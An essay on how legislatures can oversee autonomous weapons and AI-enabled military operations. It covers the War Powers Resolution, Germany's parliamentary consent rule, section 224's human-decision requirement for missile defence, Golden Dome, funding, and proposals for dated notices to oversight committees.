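There is a reasonable case for the administration's reading. The law covers "introducing" armed forces into hostilities, which suggests sending people into danger, and Congress wrote it when conscripts were dying in Vietnam. A drone launched from a distant ship arguably introduces no one into hostilities. But the law's stated purpose is also to ensure the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president, and an attack can start a war whether or not the attacker was in danger. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* concluded that the strikes would break the law once the 60 days were up. The administration had made its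 position harder to defend in early October by telling Congress that the country was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, a claim it needed to justify killing the crews. The House committee of 1973 had considered "hostilities" the broader term, so it is difficult to see how the strikes could be part of an armed conflict and not be hostilities.

### A force with no troops at risk

Suppose an American president gave a combat control system the conquest order for the 20 km by 20 km border zone, with every operator beyond the range of the enemy's guns. Ground robots and drones might kill thousands of soldiers and occupy the homes of 40,000 people. Under Koh's test, the president would probably still need a vote, since nobody could call the means limited or the risk of escalation small. Under the 2025 test, the clock would never start, because no servicemembers would be in harm's way.

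The president would also be making a prediction about the enemy's ability to strike back. Distance protected the Americans from the boats' crews because those crews had no weapons that could reach a warship. Iran did have such weapons in 2026, and its attacks damaged more than a dozen bases in the Middle East, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Operators can be safe at their consoles while the enemy retaliates against other Americans for what the machines do.

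Presidents can also avoid the 60-day limit by ordering short missions. They have sometimes treated attacks on the same enemy, even a few days apart, as separate events that each end quickly, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group. Twenty consecutive 72-hour orders would fill 60 days, but if each is a separate event, the count never passes the third day.

A president can also declare the hostilities over. The American war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and on 1 May, as the 60 days ran out, the White House told Congress that a ceasefire on 7 April had "terminated" the hostilities. Just Security replied that the operations still under way were hostilities even on the administration's own definition. Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* was more sympathetic. Software would make this manoeuvre much easier, because a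 combat control system can stop firing on day 59 and start again the following week without having to ship people and equipment home, as a withdrawing army must.

In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* (2015), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued that the Resolution's key terms, "armed forces" and "hostilities", would not cover much of the fighting that new technology makes possible, and that Congress should amend it. One amendment would start the law's time limit whenever the United States uses force against people or territory abroad, whatever fires the weapon, and would add up the days of firing over a year. Three-day missions totalling two months would then use up the same allowance as two months of continuous war.

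But such an amendment, like an order to stop a particular war, would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. The 1973 law let Congress recall troops by a resolution that the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, is generally thought to have invalidated that power. Trump vetoed resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override either. A president can therefore keep a war going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. The clock was valuable because it put the burden on the president to find a majority, and the "harm's way" argument shifts the burden back to Congress.

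### Germany's parliamentary army

In July 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on cases about German forces in Somalia, over Bosnia and in the Adriatic. It held that the government must get the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for any armed deployment abroad, normally before it begins. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must ask for consent without delay and bring the forces home if the Bundestag refuses. The court inferred this rule, which the constitution does not state explicitly, from provisions that tie the armed forces to parliament and from German constitutional practice since 1918.

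A 2005 act sets out what the government's request must contain: the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw consent later. Several of the required items match the fields in the order for the border zone. A German government could not leave the area and time of a foreign mission entirely to the commander, because it must put both to a vote, but it does not have to list the types of target that software may choose.

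The act defines a deployment by whether "soldiers" are involved in an armed operation, or can expect to be. Read literally, it might not cover a force made up only of machines, because the maximum number of soldiers would be zero. German lawyers have debated this kind of problem mostly over cyberattacks, which soldiers also carry out remotely, from desks in Germany. The government has accepted that military cyber operations abroad fall under the same requirement for parliamentary approval.

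A 2008 judgment makes the literal reading hard to defend for drones as well. German airmen had flown in unarmed NATO radar planes over Turkey in early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade neighbouring Iraq. The government did not ask the Bundestag for approval, and the court ruled that it should have. It held that people who supply information that matters for the use of weapons, or who can order others to fire, are involved in an armed operation even if they carry no weapons, and that doubtful cases should go in parliament's favour. By that standard, an officer who activates a combat control system from a headquarters near Potsdam would surely be involved, even if nobody can shoot back at her.

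The harder case is a system that stays switched on for months and fires when its sensors detect a trigger, without anyone giving an order at that moment. The 2008 reasoning most naturally implies that the Bundestag must consent when people set the system's limits and activate it, because there is no later human decision to approve.

Parliamentary consent is a weaker check on fast missions. In February 2011 German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Nafurah in Libya in an operation that lasted a few hours. The court held in 2015 that even an armed deployment this small needed consent in principle. But because the emergency was over before the Bundestag could have voted, the government only had to inform it afterwards. A 72-hour defensive mission might also end before a vote was possible. A government planning a conquest could not use this exception, because it would have had time to seek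 a vote during the weeks it spent preparing the attack.

German governments usually have a parliamentary majority, which makes consent easier to get. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on joining the American campaign after the September 11 attacks to a vote of confidence in himself, and won with two votes more than he needed. The Bundestag seems never to have refused a request. The consent requirement has had a clearer effect on the terms of mandates, which kept most German troops in Afghanistan to Kabul and the north. Enforcement is also far stronger than in the United States. An opposition party's parliamentary group brought the case about the radar planes, whereas the Americans who sued over Libya could not get a hearing on the merits.

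### The dispute over an automatic shield

Approval works best when there is time to ask for it. Missile defence can leave only a few seconds for it, so in the 1980s Congress forbade one kind of automation in advance.

President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative in a March 1983 speech that described technology to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" (National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). Many designs would have attacked a missile in its boost phase, while its engines were still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and fragile, and it has not yet released its warheads, so one hit can destroy them all.

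A rough calculation shows why this worried people. The time left for a decision is the missile's burn time, minus the time needed to detect and track it, minus the interceptor's flight time. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and tracking takes 60. An interceptor 500 km away, averaging 5 km a second, needs another 100, which leaves 20 seconds to decide. That may be enough for an officer at a console, but not for waking a president and getting a decision. If the enemy builds missiles that burn for only 120 seconds, the interceptor would arrive 40 seconds too late even if a computer decided instantly, unless it were based closer.

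At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be out of the decision-making process. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied that he certainly hadn't.

Computer scientists objected mainly that nobody could trust the software. David Parnas had resigned from the programme's computing panel because the software could not be tested realistically. Others pointed to past false warnings. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a missile attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced warnings of a massive Soviet strike. People doubted both warnings, and the United States did not retaliate. An automatic shield might have fired. Interceptors aimed at the moon would have done little harm, but a shield that wrongly identified a crewed Soviet space launch as an attack could have killed the cosmonauts.

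The programme's remaining advisers disagreed with Parnas. They reported in late 1985 that the software was feasible if designers split the shield into loosely connected parts, so that one part's failure would not bring down the rest. In 1988, however, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. Congress could judge the Pentagon's claims because it employed its own experts at the office, which it closed in 1995.

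At the time, people confused the question of whether a shield would be reliable with the separate question of who should have the authority to fire it. Even a shield that worked perfectly would have taken the decision to fire away from elected leaders.

### What section 224 forbids

Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) says that no federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of command systems that would let strategic defences fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase (when a missile's last stage releases its warheads) "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The section was still in the official compilation of the act published in February 2025, which marks a neighbouring section as repealed.

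The ban covers planning and funding as well as use, so Congress did not have to wait for a finished weapon. In most other respects it is narrow. Section 224 does not apply once the warheads are coasting through space or falling towards their targets. It also does not require the president to decide. An "appropriate level of authority" could be a colonel, and the Pentagon later used the same flexible word, "appropriate", to describe human judgment in its directive on autonomous weapons. Section 224 therefore keeps the shield under human control, but whether civilians control it depends on whoever decides which level is appropriate.

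It is also unclear what the person must decide. If somebody must approve each interception, the law rules out most boost-phase defences, because 20 seconds is not enough time to approve interceptions of hundreds of missiles. But the law rules out very little if switching the shield to automatic for a week also counts as an affirmative human decision. The phrase about initiating "the directing of damaging or lethal fire" fits the stricter reading better, since it ties the decision to the start of the firing. The wording is still open to argument, though, and the government's lawyers would probably choose the looser reading.

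In section 226 of the original act, Congress also barred the deployment of any missile defence unless authorised by law. It reversed its general position in 1999, making it national policy to deploy a limited missile defence as soon as technology allowed.

### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national shield in January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles during their boost phase, so section 224 matters again. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes by 2028, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026).

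General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said on 14 September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that its operators can hand over more of the work to software as an attack becomes faster and heavier. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further, saying that defence against hypersonic weapons and mass attacks needs command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025).

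Porter is probably right that nobody can approve each shot in a large attack. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, agree with her. They compare Guetlein's scheme to a slider and ask who moves it, who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens when an opponent has learned what moves it. Suppose the system switches to automatic whenever it detects more than 20 launches in a minute. An enemy could fire 21 cheap rockets within a minute to trigger the switch, study how the system chooses its targets, and use up its interceptors before the real attack.

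If a person sets the missile shield's level of autonomy, they have to raise it before the missiles launch, based on an intelligence warning. Warnings can last for weeks, so the shield might stay on automatic through a whole crisis, and it would be hard to choose when to switch it back. In 2003, Patriot batteries kept settings meant for heavy missile attacks that mostly never came.

Moving the slider is an advance authorisation, much like the one Eisenhower spent two years wording. There is no public sign that anyone has done comparable work for Golden Dome. Gopalaswamy and Dant found that the contracts awarded so far cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but include no rule connecting the sensors to the weapons. They want rules written in advance and rehearsed, on the model of Israel's civil defence command, whose radars can set off sirens in seconds without human intervention. But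 a mistaken interception may destroy another country's rocket, whereas a false alarm sends people to a shelter.

Section 224 may already limit the slider for the boost phase. It bans developing any command system that "would permit" fire without a human decision. A system with a fully automatic setting arguably permits this, even if the slider stays at the human end throughout peacetime. The government's best answer is that moving the slider is the human decision. Congress could settle this by naming the official who may move it and making the setting expire after a fixed number of hours unless that official renews it. It could also restrict automatic fire to missiles that rise from named areas on a course towards the United States. These limits would not slow an interception because they would be set beforehand.

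The missile defence text in the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, had no such rule. It would have required a plan, within 180 days, for buying the shield's munitions. Congress also became involved late. Guetlein says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* that he was not allowed to start talking to Congress until September 2025, and that he had briefed more than 350 firms.

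### The power of the purse

Congress has ended a war by refusing to pay for it. In 1973 it cut off money for American combat in Indochina from 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Threatening to cut off money works because wars are expensive to continue. The Iran war had cost about $29 billion by May 2026, excluding repairs to the bases.

A legislature's control of funding may be less effective over a force of machines. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so legislators must regularly decide whether to keep one. In 1904 government lawyers concluded that the limit covers raising and supporting the army but not the weapons it uses. A force made up mostly of drones is mostly equipment, so Congress can pay for it once and a later president can use it without asking for much more than fuel, repairs and the operators' wages.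 Drones wear out and software needs constant updating, so the money would eventually run out, but perhaps only after a short war had ended.

The Pentagon's funding request makes this worse. It wanted a large part of its 2027 spending to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. About 97% of the $17.5 billion request for Golden Dome was to come that way, Novelly reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). So was over $53 billion of the nearly $55 billion for autonomous warfare. Reconciliation money can last for years, and the defence money in the 2025 law stays available until September 2029. Senate rules also let any senator challenge a provision that has no real effect on the budget, and a requirement for human judgment over the use of force would be an obvious candidate for removal.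 Congress could therefore provide more money for autonomous weapons than ever before and find it harder than usual to attach conditions.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the Senate's annual defence spending bill, has resisted relying on one-time funding. It recommended almost $92 billion more than the president's ordinary request, and argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military needs steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not be enough. Annual bills also let legislators ask each year what they are paying for.

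### A command in search of a law

The Autonomous Warfare Command shows how far a government's plans can advance before the legislature decides anything. In May 2026 the Pentagon was planning a smaller body inside an existing command, and the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) warned that nearly all the new money depended on reconciliation. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a provision for a full command for robotic and autonomous systems to its defence bill. The committee wrote of "permitting" the command, and Senator Tim Kaine called the provision "permissive, not mandatory" (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026), although the Arms Control Association described it as a mandate. The House committee's bill had no equivalent provision, according to the consultancy Federal Budget IQ.

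Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, before the two chambers had agreed. He said it would have a four-star commander, "service-like authorities" and a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and he promised to ask Congress for the legislation. By late October, the start-up money still depended on a reconciliation bill that might not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

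The memo of 30 November gave the team until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces, until the end of the month to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to choose a commander. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary is to delegate powers himself under the memo.

The secretary can delegate to the command only powers that he or his subordinates already have, and he cannot give it money that Congress has not provided. Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation by statute, but a general law from 1986 already allows the president to establish such commands. The Pentagon may instead need legislation to give the command "service-like" powers to buy equipment and train its own people. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Senate committee offered only limited powers to buy and some powers to test.

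Even so, the fallback would weaken Congress's bargaining position. If the command can open on borrowed powers, Congress will have to decide whether to close an organisation that already has a general, a staff and contracts, which legislators find much harder than declining to create one. Hegseth also wants engineers and soldiers to modify weapons in rapid cycles, with decisions and money closer to front-line units, and a yearly bill is poorly suited to supervising software that changes every week.

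Congress has some leverage. The Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and can ask the nominee to say who will set the limits of an autonomous mission. In the 1980s Congress created the Special Operations Command against the Pentagon's wishes, gave it its own budget and required a civilian assistant secretary to oversee special operations. Legislators could follow that precedent and demand a civilian counterpart for the Autonomous Warfare Command in return for the powers that Hegseth wants.

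### The 2027 defence bill

The annual defence bill is the obvious place for such a bargain. Several senators proposed rules for autonomous weapons in June 2026, including Mark Kelly in *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026) and Adam Schiff in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee adopted most of a third text, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it.

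The committee's text keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". To make these words more specific, it would require that people be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system have a fail-safe for manual control, and that it record the data and logic it used to select targets. The military would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The text would bar software from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. The text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

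Writing the existing review process into law would be a gain, because a defense secretary could no longer change it without Congress. The requirement to supervise and stop a system could be hard for a jammed drone following a map to meet. Most of these rules are about human control, however. They specify what a weapon must be able to do, but not which elected civilian, if any, approves the area, the hours and the targets.

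The House passed its own bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The committee's June wording may therefore not become law. Groups such as the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, were still pressing for safeguards in October. The compromise promotes automation in several places. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, and a plan for army formations built around drones.

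Congress chose to ask for more information about the use of force. The compromise defence bill authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran (The Defense Post, *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits*, 2026). It does add oversight of that war and of operations against drug cartels (Myers, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, 2026).

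These rules also need people to apply them. The Senate committee would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

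## What legislatures are told about particular operations

More reporting on the use of force will help Congress only if its members can understand it. The law professor Ashley Deeks doubts that they can when an operation is secret and relies on AI, a combination she calls a "double black box". In *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast by Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja about her book of the same name, the outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security work. The inner box is the AI itself, whose workings even the people who run it may not understand. A government can get a committee past the secrecy by giving it security clearances, but the committee may then learn only that the software scored a vehicle at 0.9 and fired.

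*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, says that legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers have a similar problem, especially when a contractor trained the software on data the lawyers cannot trace. Deeks also thinks Congress may have little interest in this work, because both parties see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

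### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

In his account of monitoring, Feaver borrows the terms "police patrols" and "fire alarms" from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer waiting for complaints (fire alarms) to making routine inspections (police patrols), because inspections are expensive and much of the effort goes into checking agencies that are behaving well.

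Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints from outside, works only if someone knows what happened and can tell them. Suppose an autonomous system defending a border zone burns a bus at night. The survivors know that something hit them, but not whether a soldier or a program chose the bus, or whether the program stayed within its limits. An engineer who can read the log may go to prison for showing it to a reporter. If the bus was on the far side of the border, its passengers have no member of parliament to write to. Secrecy therefore leaves committees dependent on police-patrol oversight, in which they look for problems themselves, and they have the least reason to undertake that kind.

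Congress inspects weapons programmes through its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. In October the office published a report in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. But an audit of how the Pentagon builds a weapon does not show where commanders have used it.

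### Six oversight bodies

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether a legislature could lawfully receive that kind of news about autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that attacks other computers without a person approving each attack. They scored oversight bodies in six democracies on five criteria: a legal right to classified material, the power to compel evidence, closed sessions, the ability to publish a finding, and a remit that covers military AI or cyber operations.

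Every body except India's has some legal access to secrets and meets behind closed doors. Malik and colleagues found this less encouraging once they noticed that the criteria measure access to secrets in general, whereas a notice would concern one operation under way or about to start. Several of the statutes that give access to secrets specifically exclude such operations.

| Body | Right to secret material | Power to compel evidence | Public finding | Obstacle to a notice about a current operation |
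|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the prime minister's review | Committee and prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| US: House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Limited | None for covert action; other rules apply to military operations |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | No right to operational secrets |
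| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | Yes, but the government may refuse | No | Limited | Oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | Limited | Annual report | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

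Malik and colleagues think these gaps come from a political bargain in which governments shared secrets with legislators, who promised in return not to second-guess operations in progress. The British rule gives a veto to the head of the government under scrutiny. The French rule withholds the instructions that a notice would need to report. By Malik and colleagues' count, at most one of the six, the American pair of intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action, which the law treats as an intelligence activity.

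Malik and colleagues take Canada as their model for reform. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity, unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons for blocking a review and must lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would keep this arrangement and add a duty to notify the committee when the government authorises an operation. The committee would then have a record from the start, even if it had to wait to investigate.

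The count of "at most one" is probably too low. The British act also lets the committee consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to, or if the government volunteers the information. The British government could therefore lawfully send a notice, but would not have to.

Five of the six entries are also intelligence committees, and parliaments are often informed of military operations in other ways. Since 2008 the French constitution has required the government to inform parliament of an armed intervention abroad, including its aims, within three days of its start. In Germany the whole Bundestag votes on such deployments. Under these rules legislators learn about the mission as a whole and not about what its software may do, but the rules are a much better basis for a notice than the table suggests.

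Malik and colleagues did the scoring themselves and checked it with a language model. Three copies of the model scored the same bodies from the same statutes and answered a sixth question, whether each body could receive material on a particular current or proposed operation. All three agreed on 30 of 36 cells. Their Fleiss kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. The copies matched the researchers' scores exactly in just 53% of cells, mostly because they gave "partial" where the researchers had given "yes".

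On the sixth question, all three copies answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the rest. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. These copies also worked only from laws that Malik and colleagues had selected, so they could not have detected that a relevant law was missing.

### When the American clock starts

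Malik and colleagues contrast two duties of the US defense secretary. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as an attempt to kill or capture a named person. The secretary must also have officials brief the committees once a quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. They point out that legislators cannot see the decision to release one particular autonomous tool in a single briefing on three months of activity.

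Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation", whether offensive or defensive. It applies to operations against terrorist groups, or against countries the United States is not openly fighting, if officials rate at least one of the listed risks, including collateral effects, political retaliation and unwanted detection, as medium or high. Section 396 requires the secretary to give notice within 48 hours of using an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Neither section covers covert action, which has its own rules.

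The United States does not rely on a quarterly briefing alone, but Malik and colleagues are still right about the timing. The 48 hours run from the operation or the use of the weapon, not from the decision to authorise it. If officials release a program that spreads through an enemy's networks for three months and treat that as one operation, section 395 lets them wait until the fourth month to report it. A 72-hour limit that started at authorisation would be longer, but officials would have to report about three months sooner.

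Malik and colleagues also describe the 48-hour rule for physical operations too narrowly. The rule, Section 130f in the U.S. Code, covers operations "in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners" as well as rescues and strikes on named people. It would probably cover an American area defence mission that fired on attackers. Until 2021 the section exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. It does not list what a notice must contain. The secretary writes the procedures, but must tell the committees about any change 14 days before adopting it.

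### Reports on weapons

Congress has required reports on autonomous weapons in three annual defence acts. Section 251 of the 2024 act gives the defence secretary 30 days to report and explain any change to Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If the Pentagon has signed the update President Trump ordered in June, the committees should hear of it within a month of the signing, even if the public does not.

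Section 1066 of the 2025 act, the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, added a yearly report. Until 2029 the secretary must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, rejected or exempted from review, and those still under review. Section 1061 of the 2026 act, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets out the 30-day notice of exemptions, which must describe the weapon, the reason for the exemption and its duration. This notice matters most in urgent cases, because the deputy secretary can grant exemptions for "urgent military need".

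The first annual report was due on 31 December 2025. The law requires an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary, but does not require anyone to publish it. No copy seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in March 2026, describes the reporting requirement but does not cite a report.

The list also depends on what the Pentagon counts as autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a specific group that an operator has selected, but it is unclear whether drones that now hunt for individual tanks are still attacking that group. If the Pentagon decides they are, it can count the swarm as semi-autonomous and leave it off the list. It can also leave out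 autonomous cyber weapons, since the directive does not apply to them.

None of these three sections requires the Pentagon to report each use of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service suggested in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that Congress could require notification when these weapons are used. In June, Representative Ilhan Omar proposed a smaller change in her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026), which would require the yearly report to also assess how the military reviews and uses these weapons in a way that keeps human commanders responsible. That might improve the report, but legislators would still get a general assessment once a year.

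### A notice within 72 hours

Deeks wants Congress to set up a joint committee on AI and to require notice of certain national security decisions that involve AI, on the model of the War Powers Resolution. Patel objects that such notices depend on there being separate, identifiable actions, whereas software that helps command a battlefield may run continuously. Congress would first have to decide which events require notice.

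Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify a legislative committee with access to secret information within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous systems. The requirement would cover systems that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one, when they are used in offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment, and that somebody had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects. The government would keep the underlying secret evidence.

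The committee could then question, in closed session, the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment. It could ask whether they had read the authorisation, what they had weighed against the military gain, and who had approved the result. Malik and colleagues include this step because officials can easily write a notice with little substance but would struggle to keep up a false story through several rounds of questions. The committee would then publish its finding with the secrets removed. A government that sent no notice would trigger a separate duty to report.

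Proponents of dated notices acknowledge that questioning requires legislators to go looking for problems, which legislators tend to neglect. They argue that a dated notice turns this open-ended duty into a limited duty to respond, though they know of no direct test of this idea. A notice also has to reach enough people to be useful. For the most sensitive covert actions, a president may brief only eight members of Congress, who have often complained that they can neither consult their staff nor speak in public.

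Questioning could matter a good deal for defensive systems, because the reviewers are under pressure to be quick. In a November memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). If a lawyer takes an extra week to review an interceptor, the delay may be recorded as a risk, while a lawyer who approves it with little scrutiny leaves no such record. A written notice would show that both had completed a review, but a committee could ask how long each had spent on it.

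Malik and colleagues test their idea against three cyber operations, which do little to support it. They find no democratic review of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; or Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. But Russia and China have no independent legislature that could have acted on a notice. The paper's claim that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet beforehand is based on a journalist's book. Notices of covert action are secret, so it is hard for an outsider to be sure that nobody sent one.

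Their trigger has a more basic fault. As first drafted, it applies once the government has established "command attribution", which they define to mean that the commander knew or should have known what the system would do and failed to take reasonable measures against its unlawful use. That is the test for a commander's criminal responsibility, and no government will make that finding about its own general just to trigger a duty to write to parliament. Malik and colleagues see part of the problem. They concede that a government could avoid the duty by never making the finding, so they propose attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. This works only if the law also drops the criminal test.

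The proposal excludes purely defensive tools so as not to discourage their use. If a legislature extended it from cyber weapons to armed machines, this exclusion would exempt the order to defend the border zone, under which a machine may kill people for three days without further human approval. It would also give every government a reason to call its operations defensive. Section 130f includes self-defence, so it is the better model here.

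### The border-zone notice

Suppose a cabinet authorises the 72-hour defence of the zone at noon on Monday and the system starts at six that evening. A notice due within 72 hours could arrive as late as noon on Thursday, six hours before the mission ends. For an order this short, the notice should go out when the system starts. That is easy enough because the order is already in writing and contains most of what the committee needs.

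| The notice should give | Defence of the zone | Seizure of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The 400 square km, and the places inside it where the system may not fire | The same, plus the routes in and any land beyond the zone that the system may strike |
| Targets | The types of vehicle, drone and missile it may attack | The same for an assault, including soldiers who have not fired, and how the system treats people who surrender |
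| Settings | How sure the system must be before it fires at a vehicle, and which minister approved that figure | The same, plus how many civilian deaths a commander may accept for each kind of target |
| Expected harm | The chance of hitting civilians, for this order and for likely renewals | How many of the 40,000 residents will probably stay, and how many may die |
| Reviewers | Who tested the system and checked the law, and how long they had | The same, plus who judged the risk of a wider war |
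| End | Who may renew or stop the order | Who will govern the residents, and when the force will leave |

The line on expected harm should give a number, not just confirm that somebody has considered proportionality. If 600 civilian vehicles a day pass the system's sensors, and tests put the chance of wrongly firing at any one of them at 1 in 10,000, then over three days the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 16%. If the cabinet renews the order until it has run for 60 days, the probability rises to about 97%, with three or four attacks on civilians expected. Twenty separate notices might each report a risk of 16%. The committee needs the running total because a legislator who would accept a 16% risk might well refuse a 97% one.

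Renewals also suggest an answer to Patel's objection. A system may run continuously, but people still authorise it, switch it on, extend its time and loosen its limits. Each of these is a dated event that the government can report. The government should also report the system's first attack, because that is when force is first used under an advance authorisation. A committee that hears about these events does not need to follow every calculation the software makes in between.

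Part of the notice for the defence order could be public. The neighbour will soon learn that the zone contains armed machines, and farmers who live there need to know which roads are dangerous and for how long. The places where the system may not fire and its exact threshold for firing should stay secret, since an enemy could exploit both.

Even a perfect notice sent at the start of the seizure would come too late, because signing the order is already the decision to start killing. The legislature needs to vote before the order is signed, in closed session if surprise is essential, and it needs the information in the right-hand column when it votes.

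Current American law would require less than this. Section 130f requires notice within 48 hours after an operation, so notice of the defence order could arrive five days after the system started, or much later if the Pentagon treated a string of renewals as one operation. Section 130f would cover the seizure only if the president described it as self-defence or the defence of a partner, since an assault on a whole garrison does not target specific individuals. He probably would, because self-defence is the usual legal justification for such an attack. But an order to hold captured ground has no obvious end, and on a literal reading the 48 hours might not begin until the machines had left.

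## Surveys and experiments on public consent and human supervision

Legislators who receive notice of an autonomous mission have more reason to question it if their voters object to such missions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey from early 2026 in which the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses are non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, the AI identifies targets for air strikes, suggests attacks during combat, or runs a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

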